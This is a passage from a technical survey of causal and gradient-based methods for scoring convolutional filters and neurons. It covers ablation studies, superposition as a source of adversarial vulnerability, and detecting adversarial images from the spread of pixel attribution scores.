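Single removal fails for redundant filters because it tests each filter only while all the others are present. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, tests it in every possible company. Remove all the filters one after another in some order and note how much the probability falls when filter i goes. The Shapley value is the average of that fall over all orders. For a set F of n filters, where v(S) is the probability with only the filters in S present,

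φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the filters in S are still there after i goes.

Two redundant filters can be removed in two orders. In either order, removing the first filter has no effect and removing the second changes the label. Each filter therefore has an effect of 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 1/2. Shapley values always add up to the total effect of removing all the filters, here 1, so the method splits the credit for the label between the two filters.

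The Shapley value also gives each filter 1/2 when the label needs both, because removing either one first destroys the label and removing the other then changes nothing. Single removal distinguishes the two cases, giving 0 to each redundant filter and 1 to each indispensable one. Responsibility also distinguishes them, giving 1/2 and 1. When the label needs any two of three filters, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. You therefore can't tell from a Shapley value alone whether the network would have kept the label without the filter.

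In the panda example, the Shapley values are 0.446, 0.144 and −0.137. They add up to 0.453, the drop in probability from 0.953 with all three filters to 0.5 with none of them. The second and third filters now have nearly equal and opposite scores, as their contributions to the margin suggest they should. This is because the average includes orders in which the probability starts far from 1.

An exact calculation would have to test every set of filters, so researchers put the filters in random orders and average each filter's effect over those orders. Each order takes 512 partial passes. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. For one of the redundant filters, whose effect is 0 or 1 with equal chance, 100 orders give a typical error of 0.05. That is accurate enough for such a filter, but far too imprecise to rank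 filters whose values differ by 0.001. The Neuron Shapley study addressed the amount of computation this requires across a whole network.

Shapley values also depend more than CI does on network states that never occurred in training. Halfway through a random order, half of the layer's filters are missing. No photograph produces a state close to this one, but the panda probability in that state still counts towards every filter's average.

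### Turning filter scores into heat maps

A list of 512 scores means little to a person. Class activation maps turn it into a picture by laying the feature maps over each other, each multiplied by its filter's score:

heat map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ).

Aᵏ is the feature map of filter k, wₖ is its score, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A filter with a score of 1 and a value of 4 over the panda's ears adds 4 to the heat map there. One with a score of 1/2 and a value of 6 adds 3. Software then enlarges the heat map from 14 by 14 to the size of the photograph. The enlarged map looks more exact than it is, because each of the original 196 values can depend on most of the photograph.

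CexCNN, the method in Debbi's *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), scores filters using responsibility and blame. Unlike CI, responsibility gives a redundant filter some credit. Blame, which Chockler and Halpern defined alongside responsibility, is the responsibility one would expect when unsure which situation one is in. CexCNN projects the weighted filters onto the image to find the features that contributed most to the decision, and uses the scores to prune filters that matter little.

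Explaining why an image was classified as it was doesn't require analyzing filters. The tool in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) calculates responsibility for parts of the image without using the network's internals. For one photograph of a ladybug, it found an explanation covering only 0.03% of the image. But scores for regions of an image don't show which filters an attack uses.

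In SUNY, Xuan and colleagues produce two heat maps, one for necessity and one for sufficiency. They first score each filter's necessity by removing it alone, and its sufficiency by removing all the others. They then shortlist the filters with the higher scores, separately for necessity and sufficiency. Within each shortlist they estimate Shapley values by sampling, and they assign zero to every filter outside it.

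The shortlists save time and also make the necessity and sufficiency maps differ. A Shapley calculation over all the filters would give the same values for both, because reversing an order of removal gives an order of putting filters back, and the average includes both orders. Xuan and colleagues leave the filters outside the shortlist in place for the necessity map and switch them off for the sufficiency map. However, using shortlists brings back a weakness of removing filters one at a time. A redundant filter has no necessity when tested alone, so it will tend to miss the necessity shortlist and never reach the Shapley stage, which would have assigned it some importance. It can still appear in the sufficiency map.

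Their bird examples show why having two maps can be useful. They trained VGG16 to distinguish 200 species and looked at its errors. For all the kingfishers, the sufficiency maps highlight the head and banded neck, which the species share, while the necessity maps highlight the belly, which differs between species. In one photograph of a belted kingfisher, the necessity map highlights the clearly visible red on the belly, and the network misclassifies the bird as a ringed kingfisher, a species with a red belly. These are a few chosen photographs, so they illustrate the idea but don't show how often it works.

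In a broader test, Xuan and colleagues deleted pixels from each image, starting with the most highlighted, and measured the area under the probability curve as the probability fell. A good map gives a small area. They also added pixels back to a blurred image and measured the area under that curve, which is large for a good map. The overall score is the second area minus the first.

| Method, on ImageNet | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
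|---|---|---|
| CexCNN (responsibility) | 0.486 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM (gradients) | 0.502 | 0.509 |
| RISE (random masking of the image) | 0.500 | 0.563 |
| SUNY, removing filters | 0.537 | 0.553 |
| SUNY, masking the image with feature maps | 0.546 | 0.567 |

Responsibility weights did worse than gradients, which take far less computation. SUNY did best on VGG16, but on ResNet50, RISE beat the version of SUNY that removes filters, contrary to Xuan and colleagues' summary of their results. The test removes parts of the image, so it may favour methods that do the same.

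CexCNN also beat Grad-CAM on VGG16, by 65% to 58%, in how much of each map falls inside a box drawn around the object. Maps score well on this measure when they highlight the place where a person would say the object is. If the network recognises sleds by the snow around them, a map that accurately showed this would score badly.

### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one internal value changes slightly. The network's software can calculate it for every value in every layer without removing any part of the network. This requires one backward pass, which works from the output back towards the image and takes at most about as much computation as a few forward passes.

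Grad-CAM, the most widely used of these methods, averages the gradient over each feature map. As *Smooth Grad-CAM++* sets out, the weight of filter k for class c is

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂Yᶜ / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

where Yᶜ is the score of the class, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of the feature map at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions, 196 in VGG16's last convolutional layer. The weight is therefore proportional to how fast the class score would rise if every value in the map rose together.

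Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that gradients and removals are both versions of the individual causal effect, which is the output with an internal or input value set to some number α, minus the output without any intervention. Setting α to zero gives the effect of a removal, with the sign reversed. Setting α to the current value plus a tiny amount, then dividing the effect by that amount, gives the gradient. The two agree when the output is a straight-line function of the filter and can differ otherwise.

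The gradient and the effect of removing a filter disagree most clearly when the logit saturates. Suppose a class's logit is 5 − max(0, 4 − a), where a is the filter's output, and a = 6 for a given photograph. The logit is then 5, and small changes to a don't affect it, so the gradient is zero. But removing the filter lowers the logit to 1. Chattopadhyay and colleagues make the same point about flat regions of a network's function in general, and Xuan and colleagues give it as a reason to avoid gradients.

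The gradient and the effect of removal can also differ in sign. If the logit is a − 2 × max(0, a − 2) and a = 3, the logit is 1. The gradient is −1, because slightly reducing a would raise the logit. Measured by removal, the filter's contribution is +1, because the logit would fall to 0 without it. Both results are correct, but they describe changes of different sizes. The two measures can also disagree when a filter is inactive, since removing it changes nothing but its gradient can be large. This does not affect Grad-CAM's heat maps, which multiply the weight by a feature map that is all zeros in this case, but it would affect a detector that used the weights alone.

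Grad-CAM's averaging introduces another error. Because VGG16 weights each position separately, a filter can raise a logit at one position and lower it at another. For example, if a filter's map has two positions, with gradients of +1 and −1 and values of 5 and 0, the average gradient is zero. Grad-CAM therefore gives the filter zero weight, although removing it would lower the logit by 5. Multiplying each value by its gradient before summing would give the right answer here.

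Averaging gradients over several states of the network can repair some of this. The method in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), called internal influence, cuts the network at one layer. Let h be the part that turns an image into that layer's values, and g the part that turns those values into some quantity of interest. The influence of value j in that layer is

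χⱼ = ∫ (∂g/∂zⱼ at z = h(x)) P(x) dx,

the gradient averaged over a distribution P of images. The distribution determines what the score is about. With a single photograph, it is the ordinary gradient. With all photographs of cats, it is the filter's typical influence on cats. The quantity of interest can be one class's logit or the difference between two, which fits adversarial images well, because there the useful question is often why the network answered "ostrich" instead of "panda". *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) applies the same idea to a language model, asking why it prefers "is" to "are", and shows that several popular attribution methods are special cases with different distributions.

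One of those special cases averages along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced in 2018, uses such a path to score hidden units. The image fades in from a blank one, and at each step the method multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to the unit by the change in the unit:

conductance of unit j = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ) (dyⱼ/dt) dt.

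F is the network's output, yⱼ is the unit's value, and t runs from 0 at the blank image to 1 at the photograph. A filter's conductance is the sum of the conductances of all the values in its map. The conductances across a whole layer add up to the output for the photograph minus the output for the blank image. If the three contributions in the panda example grow in proportion as the image fades in, the methods compare as follows.

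| Method | Filter that adds 3 | Filter that adds 1 | Filter that adds −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal (CI) | 0.453 | 0.072 | −0.029 | 0.495 |
| Shapley value | 0.446 | 0.144 | −0.137 | 0.453 |
| Gradient times contribution | 0.136 | 0.045 | −0.045 | 0.136 |
| Conductance | 0.453 | 0.151 | −0.151 | 0.453 |

The plain gradient underestimates the first filter by a factor of more than three, because it measures the slope only at the end of the path, where the probability has levelled off. Conductance also includes the steep part of the path. But the half-faded images along the path are not photographs either, and the scores change if the blank image is, say, grey instead of black.

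### Effects averaged over many images

The methods so far score a filter on a single image, except for the surrogate and for internal influence when it averages over a set of images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that single-image scores mix up the importance of one variable with the values of the others. Their example is the function y = ab, with a reference value of 2 for both variables, scored with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path as conductance does. When a = 3, the score for a is about 3.5 if b = 5 and about 51 if b = 100, although a and its reference value are the same in both cases.

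Whether this is misleading, as they say, depends on what one wants to know. Raising a from 2 to 3 raises y by 100 when b is 100, but by only 5 when b is 5. Somebody explaining one prediction would want a score that reflects this difference, but somebody describing what a does in general would not.

For the general description they use the average causal effect:

ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline.

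The first term is the average output over many inputs when variable i is set to α in all of them. The baseline is the average of that term over all possible values of α, weighted equally, unless there is a reason to choose a particular reference value. For y = ab with a reference value of 2 for a, the effect of setting a to 3 is the average of b across the inputs.

To estimate the first term directly, one would set xᵢ to α across the whole dataset, run everything and repeat for each α and each variable. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead approximate the network by a curved surface around the average input μ:

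E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H C).

H is the matrix of second derivatives at μ, C holds the covariances between the inputs, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. The first derivatives drop out because deviations from the average sum to zero. The formula assumes a smooth network, but VGG16's logits are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the approximation reduces to the logit at the average input.

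Chattopadhyay and colleagues calculate these effects for input values such as pixels, and they treat the hidden layers as a single function. They assume that inputs don't cause each other, though they may share a common cause. Filters within one layer meet that condition, with the photograph as the common cause, so one could extend the definition to them. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023) intervenes inside the network by changing the weights or filters that connect one unit to the next. For inputs that do influence each other, *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) divides the average effect into two parts. The direct part is the input's effect on the output when the variables it influences are held at their baseline values, and the indirect part is the effect that reaches the output through those variables.

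Averaging a filter's effect over many images can hide effects that matter for each image. If a filter raises the probability of "panda" by 0.3 on half of the photographs and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, its average effect is zero. A detector judges one image at a time, so it needs a score for that image. The average over clean images can serve only as a baseline.

### Costs and blind spots

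The costs below are for scoring all 512 filters of VGG16's last convolutional layer. A partial pass runs only the layers after it.

| Method | What the score measures | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal (CI) | Fall in the predicted class's probability without the filter | One full pass and 512 partial passes per image | Redundant filters; very confident predictions |
| Learned surrogate | Fall in a fitted model's accuracy when the filter's number is zero | Data collection and fitting once, then little per query | Anything the fitted equations miss |
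| Responsibility | Number of other changes needed before the label depends on the filter | Up to 10¹⁵⁴ sets if exact, so approximation | Size of the effect |
| SUNY | Share in the necessity or sufficiency of a shortlist | 1,024 partial passes per image for the shortlists, then sampling | Redundant filters, in the necessity map |
| Shapley value | Average effect over all orders of removal | 512 partial passes for each sampled order | Difference between redundant and jointly necessary filters |
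| Grad-CAM weight | Response of the class score to a small, uniform rise in the feature map | One forward and one backward pass per image | Saturation; positions that cancel |
| Internal influence | Gradient averaged over chosen images | One forward and one backward pass for each of those images | Effects that cancel between images |
| Conductance | Share of the change from a blank image that passes through the filter | One forward and one backward pass for each step of the path | Dependence on the blank image and the path |
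| Average causal effect | Average output over many images with the filter set to a given value | One run over the dataset per filter and value, or an approximation | Effects that cancel between images |

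## Experiments that switch filters off

Causal importance (CI) measures a filter's effect on a single prediction, while most published experiments that remove filters measure the effect on a network's accuracy over many images. These experiments are useful background for detecting adversarial images because they show how much a trained network depends on a few filters, and for which classes.

### Clean images

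Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether filters that respond mainly to one class matter more than the rest. They measured a filter's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the filter's average output on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A filter that averages 9 on pandas and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then set one filter at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's error on test images grew.

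In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, removing more selective filters tended to do less damage (rank correlation of −0.43). Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective filters might even harm a network, and that studying them one by one could be misleading. They replaced the removed filters' feature maps with zeros after finding that average maps did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks, which is consistent with the concern that an average map can be less natural than an empty one.

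Removing a filter can sharply lower accuracy on some classes even when overall accuracy barely changes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed individual filters from AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One filter in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the filters in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. A filter's selectivity predicted fairly well the largest drop in accuracy that removing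 it caused in any class.

The worst loss among 365 classes will always look bad, even if removing a filter only reshuffles errors at random. With 200 test images per class, a 10-point loss is 20 images. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues mixed the layer's filters into random combinations and removed those combinations one at a time. The worst losses were smaller than for real filters. Individual filters therefore matter more to particular classes than random combinations do, although Szegedy and colleagues found that what random mixtures of units respond to is as meaningful as what single units respond to.

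*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing filters from a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective filters. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up experiment that penalised selectivity during training and found that networks can do without it. A detector of adversarial images works on a network that is already trained, so it is enough to know what that network's filters do.

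Removing several filters has a much larger effect than removing one. Zhou and colleagues removed filters one after another, each time picking the one whose removal hurt accuracy on a given class most. Removing five filters lowered that accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of filters made almost no difference. They don't mention choosing the filters on separate images from those used to measure accuracy, so these losses may be somewhat exaggerated.

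In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ranked filters using training images, then measured how much switching them off reduced accuracy on held-out images. They studied the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained on Places. For each class, they tested how well the network could distinguish scenes of that class from all others, on a balanced test where guessing scores 50%. The four filters that mattered most for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

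| Filters removed | Ski resorts against everything else | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result for ski resorts was typical of the 365 classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 filters reduced the network's accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. So the 20 filters as a group are necessary for recognising the class and nearly sufficient for telling it from the rest. Bau and colleagues found these filters by removing one at a time, so redundancy had not hidden the filters that a class depends on most, though it may have hidden others. These results are averages over a class, and a particular photograph of a ski resort may depend on different filters.

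### Filters that attacks rely on

Bau and colleagues also applied their method to adversarial images and concluded that an attack on a classifier can be understood as an attack on the filters important to a class. If an attack makes the classifier label a ski resort "bedroom" by weakening the snow filter and strengthening the bed filter, the wrong label depends on the bed filter just as a real bedroom's label does. A detector could then identify the attack only if the attack reproduced the bedroom pattern badly or disturbed other filters.

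In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used Shapley values to find the filters that matter most to a network's performance. To reduce the number of samples needed, they developed a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which uses the results so far to choose which filters to sample next. It takes more samples of filters near the cut-off for the top group than of filters that clearly score far below it. They report that it finds the top filters orders of magnitude faster than earlier approximations.

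Removing just the 30 highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3, a large convolutional network, effectively destroyed its accuracy on ImageNet. By contrast, Bau and colleagues hardly changed VGG16's overall accuracy when they removed 20 filters, because they had chosen filters that were important to one class.

Ghorbani and Zou also used the method to identify filters that make a network vulnerable to attack, and describe removing those filters as a quick repair. If the repair works, the attacks were relying on the removed filters. The repaired network may still be vulnerable, since an attacker could make new adversarial images that rely on other filters.

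In 2021, Bai and colleagues proposed a gentler intervention called channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), where a channel is the output of one filter. They studied how adversarial images activate channels, and CAS adjusts each channel according to its importance to suppress those that attacks exploit. *CIFS* (2021) proposes a competing method and argues that CAS is not guaranteed to make a network more robust. The competing method selects channels by their relevance to the prediction, and the paper reports better robustness. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) repeats the objection to CAS almost word for word, so it is not independent support. Both methods correct channels, which can help a network without separating adversarial images from clean ones.

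### Turning down neurons in vision transformers

Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to vision transformers in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*. These networks split the picture into square patches and process them together, instead of sliding filters over it. In place of filters, they have neurons, each with one value per patch. Islam and colleagues scored a neuron by multiplying its value at each patch by the gradient there and adding up the products.

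Islam and colleagues compared 500 ImageNet photographs with adversarial copies. Their attack, IGO, alters a photograph until the network's internal representation of it matches that of another picture. In each layer, they listed the most important neurons for the copy and removed those also on the original's list. Few neurons remained in the first three of the network's 12 layers. With lists of the top 2%, the share remaining peaked at 60–70% in the later layers, then dropped sharply at the end. These differences don't by themselves indicate an attack, because two clean photographs of different things would also have different lists, and the researchers give no such comparison. The method also requires the original photograph, which someone running a detector wouldn't have.

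The NeuroShield-ViT defence identifies the neurons that are important only for adversarial copies and reduces their output, to a tenth of normal in the main experiments. The neurons were chosen using 50 pairs of images, and the defence was tested on 200 images per dataset. The table gives the accuracy of two sizes of network on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. PGD-20 and PGD-100 are PGD attacks with 20 and 100 steps.

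| Images | Larger network, no defence | Larger network, defended | Smaller network, no defence | Smaller network, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.0% | 85.7% | 81.5% | 71.0% |
| FGSM | 68.0% | 72.3% | 54.2% | 53.2% |
| IGO | 0.0% | 71.6% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| PGD-20 | 20.2% | 70.3% | 11.3% | 40.7% |
| PGD-100 | 11.7% | 71.3% | 1.0% | 33.0% |

The gains against IGO and PGD are far too large to be chance, although with 200 images each figure could be off by about six points. Turning down neurons in the first layer alone restored most of the accuracy, while turning them down only in the last few layers barely helped. This suggests that the damage starts in the early layers and spreads. The defence also worked when Islam and colleagues chose the neurons using Imagenette, a ten-class dataset, and tested on the 100-class one, with 60.0% accuracy against PGD-100.

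It is less clear that these particular neurons are the cause. An adversarial image is closely fitted to one network, so almost any change to that network might stop the attack from working. Randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise without targeting particular neurons, raised the larger network's accuracy against IGO from 0% to 45.8%. More than half of the improvement is therefore possible without knowing which neurons the attack uses. A fairer test would turn down the same number of randomly chosen neurons, as Zhou and colleagues did with filters, but Islam and colleagues don't report one. Their comparison with adversarial training, which teaches a network using adversarial images, is weak evidence because they trained on only the 200 calibration pairs. They also used only fixed attacks.

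### More features than dimensions

None of this explains why a change too faint to see can activate the wrong filters. One explanation starts with the number of features a network has to represent. In this account, a feature is any property of the image that the network represents, such as fur or stripes, and the network stores it as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of values across a layer. A layer with 512 values can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other. ResNet18, for example, has to compute the logits of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. If a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

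Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the network's reading of feature j as

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all features other than j. The product vⱼ · vᵢ measures the overlap between two directions and is zero when they are at right angles. The sum is interference. On ordinary photographs it stays small because most features are absent, but an attacker can raise many features slightly at the same time. If feature j has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 others and each of them rises by 0.05, the reading of j rises by 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument about pixels, and here it applies to features inside the network.

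The overlaps also determine what the best attack looks like. Suppose that the network's layers are linear, that the matrix W turns the input into the layer's values, and that w_panda and w_ostrich are the directions from which it reads those two classes. A change δ to the input raises ostrich's logit relative to panda's by

δ · Wᵀ(w_ostrich − w_panda).

For a δ of fixed length, its dot product with a vector is largest when the two point in the same direction. In a two-dimensional layer with panda at (1, 0) and ostrich at (0, 1), the attack pushes along (−1, 1). If dog lies at (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with the push is zero and the attack does not change the evidence for dog. If dog lies at (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41, and the attack changes the evidence for dog more than the evidence for panda or ostrich, even though the pictures may have nothing to do with dogs.

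### Toy experiments

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small artificial networks. Each input is a list of numbers that count as evidence for different classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. They could therefore check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. In networks with a third as many dimensions as classes, the changes found by PGD closely matched the direction the formula predicts. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97. In networks with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input.

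The crowding mattered more than the number of classes. Under attack, the network classified 11.1% of inputs correctly with eight classes in two dimensions, and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. The theory also explains why an adversarial image made for one network is often misclassified by another. When the training data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement of directions, 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

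Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects vulnerability to adversarial attacks and whether training for robustness affects superposition. Their networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden values and are trained to reconstruct all 100. The networks represent more features when those features are rarer in training, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how rare the features were. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. When they trained networks on attacked inputs to make them robust, superposition fell. The ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as the robust ones.

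### Superposition in image classifiers

Experiments on toy networks show that superposition can cause adversarial vulnerability, but not how much it contributes to the vulnerability of real classifiers. Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a large network. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a layer's values as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed ResNet18's layers more accurately when ResNet18 had been trained to resist attacks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, though they acknowledge the evidence is indirect.

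Stevinson and colleagues forced the final layers of vision transformers through a bottleneck of m numbers. They checked whether an attack's effects on the logits of uninvolved classes matched the overlaps between class directions. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the logit for "ship". The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, for PGD with ε = 2/255.

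| m | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of side effects with overlaps | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The third column supports the theory, though some of the correlation is built in, because when a network computes ten logits from two numbers, any push towards "car" determines how the other eight change. The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause, because the overlap between classes at this layer fell by four-fifths from the top row to the bottom, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. Stevinson and colleagues cite the nearly constant accuracy as evidence that the vulnerability does not come from a loss of capacity. The remaining vulnerability could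 come from superposition in earlier layers, which they did not control, or from something else. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

Networks without a bottleneck can behave the same way. Weight decay is a standard training method that keeps weights small, and strengthening it made a network trained on CIFAR-10 use fewer effective dimensions. As these fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The correlation was 0.14 at the weight decay used in the other experiments.

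### Brittle patterns in the data

An older explanation attributes adversarial examples to the data instead of the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. A classifier learns them because they improve its accuracy. Their main evidence, as Gorton and Lewis summarise it, comes from training on deliberately mislabelled images. Suppose someone alters pictures of dogs until a classifier calls them cats, labels them "cat", and trains a new network on images made this way. The new network then does well on clean photographs, so the alterations must have carried real information about cats.

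Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition also predicts this, because an attack would activate interfering combinations of useful features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust or brittle depending on how the network stores it. Their toy task partly supports them, since superposition alone made those networks vulnerable. But non-robust features could account for much of the vulnerability that remained in the vision transformers, and both explanations can be right.

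If an attack makes a classifier see an ostrich by adding patterns that also occur in real photographs of ostriches, the filters responsible for the wrong label may look much as they do for a real ostrich, which would make the attack harder to detect. If the attack relies on interference, it should activate combinations of features that real photographs never produce, which a detector could flag.

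Gorton and Lewis have some evidence of such combinations. They counted how many autoencoder features were active in the last stage of ResNet18. The average was 126 for clean images, 128 for FGSM and 351 for PGD. How well a detector would work also depends on how much the count varies between images, which can be estimated from the standard errors they give for 100,000 images of each kind. If these are errors over separate images and the counts are roughly bell-shaped, the count alone would have an AUC of nearly 1 against PGD and about 0.53 against FGSM, which is little better than guessing. Even this rough calculation isn't possible for filters, because the removal experiments report averages over classes or whole datasets, not how much a filter's importance varies from one clean photograph to the next.

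## Detection from the spread of attribution scores

Yang and colleagues measured how the importance scores of pixels, rather than filters, vary between clean photographs. The basic version of their detector, ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out), reduces all the scores for an image to one number.

### Masking one pixel value at a time

Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class for image x, and let x₍ᵢ₎ be the same image with pixel value i set to zero. The score of that pixel value is

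φᵢ = f(x) − f(x₍ᵢ₎).

This is Debbi's CI with a pixel value in place of a filter. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so scoring it takes 3,072 masked passes and one ordinary pass. The detector then takes the interquartile range (IQR) of the 3,072 scores:

IQR = Q(0.75) − Q(0.25),

where Q(p) is the value that a share p of the scores fall below. If a quarter of the scores are below −0.002 and a quarter are above 0.003, the IQR is 0.005. The detector flags the image if the IQR exceeds a threshold. The size of the scores in the top quarter makes no difference, so the IQR shows how much the prediction depends on ordinary pixels and not on the few most important ones. Yang and colleagues also tried the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation. Both worked, but the IQR gave the highest AUC.

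Yang and colleagues suspect instability near the decision boundary, which would explain why adversarial images have more widely spread scores, but the softmax function alone would produce some of this effect. In a network with two classes, a small change in the margin changes the probability P by about P(1 − P) times that change. This factor is about 0.25 when P is 0.55 and 0.001 when P is 0.999. If masking the pixels changes the margin by amounts with an IQR of 0.02, the IQR of the probability scores is about 0.005 for the uncertain prediction and 0.00002 for the confident one.

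The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so it normally stops just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class scores only slightly higher than any other. Classifiers usually assign much higher confidence to their predictions on clean photographs. A wide spread may therefore indicate low confidence more than an unusual mix of pixels. Yang and colleagues compare their detector with three others, but not with a test that flags low-confidence predictions, which would take one pass through the classifier instead of 3,073.

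The instability could also come from the attribution method rather than the network. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that attributions are more stable for networks trained to resist attacks, which suggests that the instability comes from the network. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that existing measures of attribution stability largely fail to account for differences in the network's output, and call for a measure that reveals weaknesses of the attribution method instead of the network. If the instability comes from the network, the detector may have less instability to detect in a network trained to resist attacks. Yang and colleagues did not test their detector on such a network.

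### Confident attacks and the multi-layer version

An attacker can defeat the basic test by pushing the image further past the decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack controls this with a parameter c, the amount by which the wrong class's logit must exceed the right one's. At c = 50, all the scores round to zero, as CI scores do when the network is very confident, so the IQR is zero. A clean photograph classified with high confidence also has a narrow spread of scores, so the test accepts the adversarial image as clean.

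Yang and colleagues looked for traces of the attack in earlier layers. If an image is almost identical to a panda in its pixels but confidently "ostrich" at the output, the network's internal values must move from one to the other along the way. They expected neurons in the middle layers to show some of that uncertainty. For a neuron n with value fₙ(x), the score of pixel value i is

φᵢ(n) = fₙ(x) − fₙ(x₍ᵢ₎).

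Each neuron thus has its own IQR. This requires no extra passes, because every masked pass already computes the neurons' values. Different neurons work on different scales, so a logistic regression combines their IQRs:

probability that x is adversarial = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σₙ wₙ IQRₙ))).

Fitting the weights wₙ and the constant b requires both adversarial and original images. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 adversarial images and their originals, and tested the result on another 1,000 pairs. Each cell below gives the AUC, followed by the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

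| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.995, 86% | 0.977, 33% | 0.967, 33% | 0.958, 7% |
| PGD | 0.999, 96% | 0.997, 99% | 0.999, 94% | 0.971, 21% |
| FGSM | 0.997, 82% | 1.000, 99% | 1.000, 99% | 0.974, 31% |

At a false-alarm rate of one per 100 clean photographs, the detector would catch most Carlini–Wagner attacks on the first network but only 7 in 100 on the last. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of detection, an attacker can submit nine adversarial images and still probably go undetected. The figures at this false-alarm rate are imprecise because the threshold depends on only the ten most suspicious of the 1,000 clean test images.

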